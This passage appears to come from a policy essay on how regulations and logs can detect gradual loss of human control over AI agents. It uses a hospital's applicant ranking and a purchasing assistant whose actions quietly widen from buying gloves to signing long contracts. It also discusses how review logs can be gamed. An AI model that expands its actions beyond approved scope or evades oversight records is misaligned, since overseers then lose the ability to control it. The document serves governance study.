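| Rule or proposal | What matters most | Likely result for the ranking | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | How far the outcome depends on the score | Probably an automated decision if another company controls the scoring; less certain if the hospital does | Data protection authorities and courts |
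| AI Act Article 6(3) | The system's purpose and influence | High-risk, however often the manager overrules it | The supplier first, then national authorities |
| Frontier rules | Catastrophic risk from advanced models | No reassessment because of the ranking alone | AI companies, with some reports to public bodies |
| Autonomy certificate | How much the agent needs its user | A low level, since the manager makes the choice | An outside body |
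| ExxonMobil's two ratings | Who carries out the action | A2, advice | The company itself |
| Loss of Control Playbook | The context, affordances and permissions | Few permissions needed; not among its high-stakes contexts | Not specified |

The three proposals were written with agents in mind, and all of them would treat this system as fairly harmless because it only produces a list. They are good at detecting when a system starts to act for itself, but much weaker when people carry out a plan they no longer judge. If the hospital asked its stock assistant for a ten-year purchasing strategy and followed every line, ExxonMobil's reviewers could still rate the assistant A2.

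The EU rules account better for influential advice, but only when it affects people in certain ways. The FDA's test for medical software depends on whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation. Under a similar test for recruitment, the manager's habit of accepting the top ten would matter little.

### Four obstacles

A safety rule usually applies at a particular event, such as a product launch, and a gradual change may not include such an event. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it can be hard to tell when control was lost. Suppose the share of an agent's actions that nobody approves rises by 5 percentage points every quarter. A rule that requires a review after a 10-point rise in one quarter will never apply, even though the share rises 40 points in two years. If the rule instead measured the rise since the last full review, it would require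 a new review after six months. Regulators can deal with many small steps if they choose a fixed starting point and know what to count.

Users make many of the changes themselves. The AI Act partly covers this, because an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties. If the manager pasted 200 applications into a chatbot and asked for the best ten, the hospital could become responsible for a high-risk system without having bought one. She may not know this, and the chatbot's supplier and the regulator might not find out. A rule for employers might work better than one for individuals, since an employer can restrict which tools its staff connect and which permissions they grant.

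Evidence that advice has become a decision is often private. OQ couldn't see why her score was low, and a rejected nurse would know even less. She would see only her own refusal, while the evidence that the ranking determines the outcome is spread over 50 vacancies. The GDPR can give her a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but she may need the hospital's records to show that the ranking counts as one. An inspector who can examine all the vacancies is much better placed to show this than any single applicant.

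Commercial pressure, by contrast, remains even when everyone can see the change. A company that requires approvals has to pay for the time they take, which is one reason to doubt that limits on permissions will last. ExxonMobil's two systems are some evidence that they will, since the company had its own reasons to avoid corrupted data and badly equipped wells. Those reasons are strongest where a mistake harms the company itself. The hospital loses little when its system wrongly rejects a good nurse, and may never find out.

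### What logs can and can't settle

Software records are a good reply to much of this pessimism. An AI agent's permissions and defaults are software settings, and software can save every change with a date. Such records make gradual growth in an agent's influence much easier to follow than growth in a colleague's, which can happen over years without anyone writing it down.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a fairly complete record of an agent's work. The system would save the agent's objectives, limits, permissions and configuration when the agent starts, then log its actions, the tools it uses, and each time a person approves or overrules something. In an illustrative example, an email agent finishes a draft, and the log shows that a rule requires approval from whoever started the task and that the agent is waiting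 for it. Cheng and colleagues haven't tested whether such records prevent harm.

Part of this will become law in the EU. High-risk systems will have to be able to record events automatically, and organisations that use them will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short to reveal a gradual change. If the manager became less careful over two years, the hospital would need a summary from each earlier period to notice.

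Suppliers can also collect records from many users. Anthropic was able to report how many Claude Code users had written standing rules because its systems had counted them. A regulator could ask every supplier of agents for the same few figures each quarter. These could include the share of actions that run without a prompt, the share of users with very broad permissions, and the default for new accounts. The figures wouldn't reveal any user's work, and companies could produce them at little cost. They would resolve much of the difficulty caused by users' changes and private records, and give regulators the fixed starting point that a gradual change lacks.

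Records of review are harder to interpret. If the manager opens a list of 200 applicants and sends ten invitations 40 seconds later, the log is strong evidence that she didn't read the applications. If she takes 20 minutes, the log doesn't show whether she spent that time considering them. Once she knows that inspectors look at the time, she can wait before clicking. The hospital would learn more by planting a few errors and seeing whether she catches them, though it would have to correct them before they affected any real applicant.

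An objective is also easier to log than the scope of the actions taken to pursue it. "Prevent shortages" can stay unchanged in the log while the assistant moves from buying gloves to signing three-year contracts. The hospital would have to track the longest commitment the assistant has made, the number of suppliers it deals with and the most it has spent in a month. The hospital could then require a new approval when any of these passed a set limit, and name someone outside the purchasing department who can refuse it.
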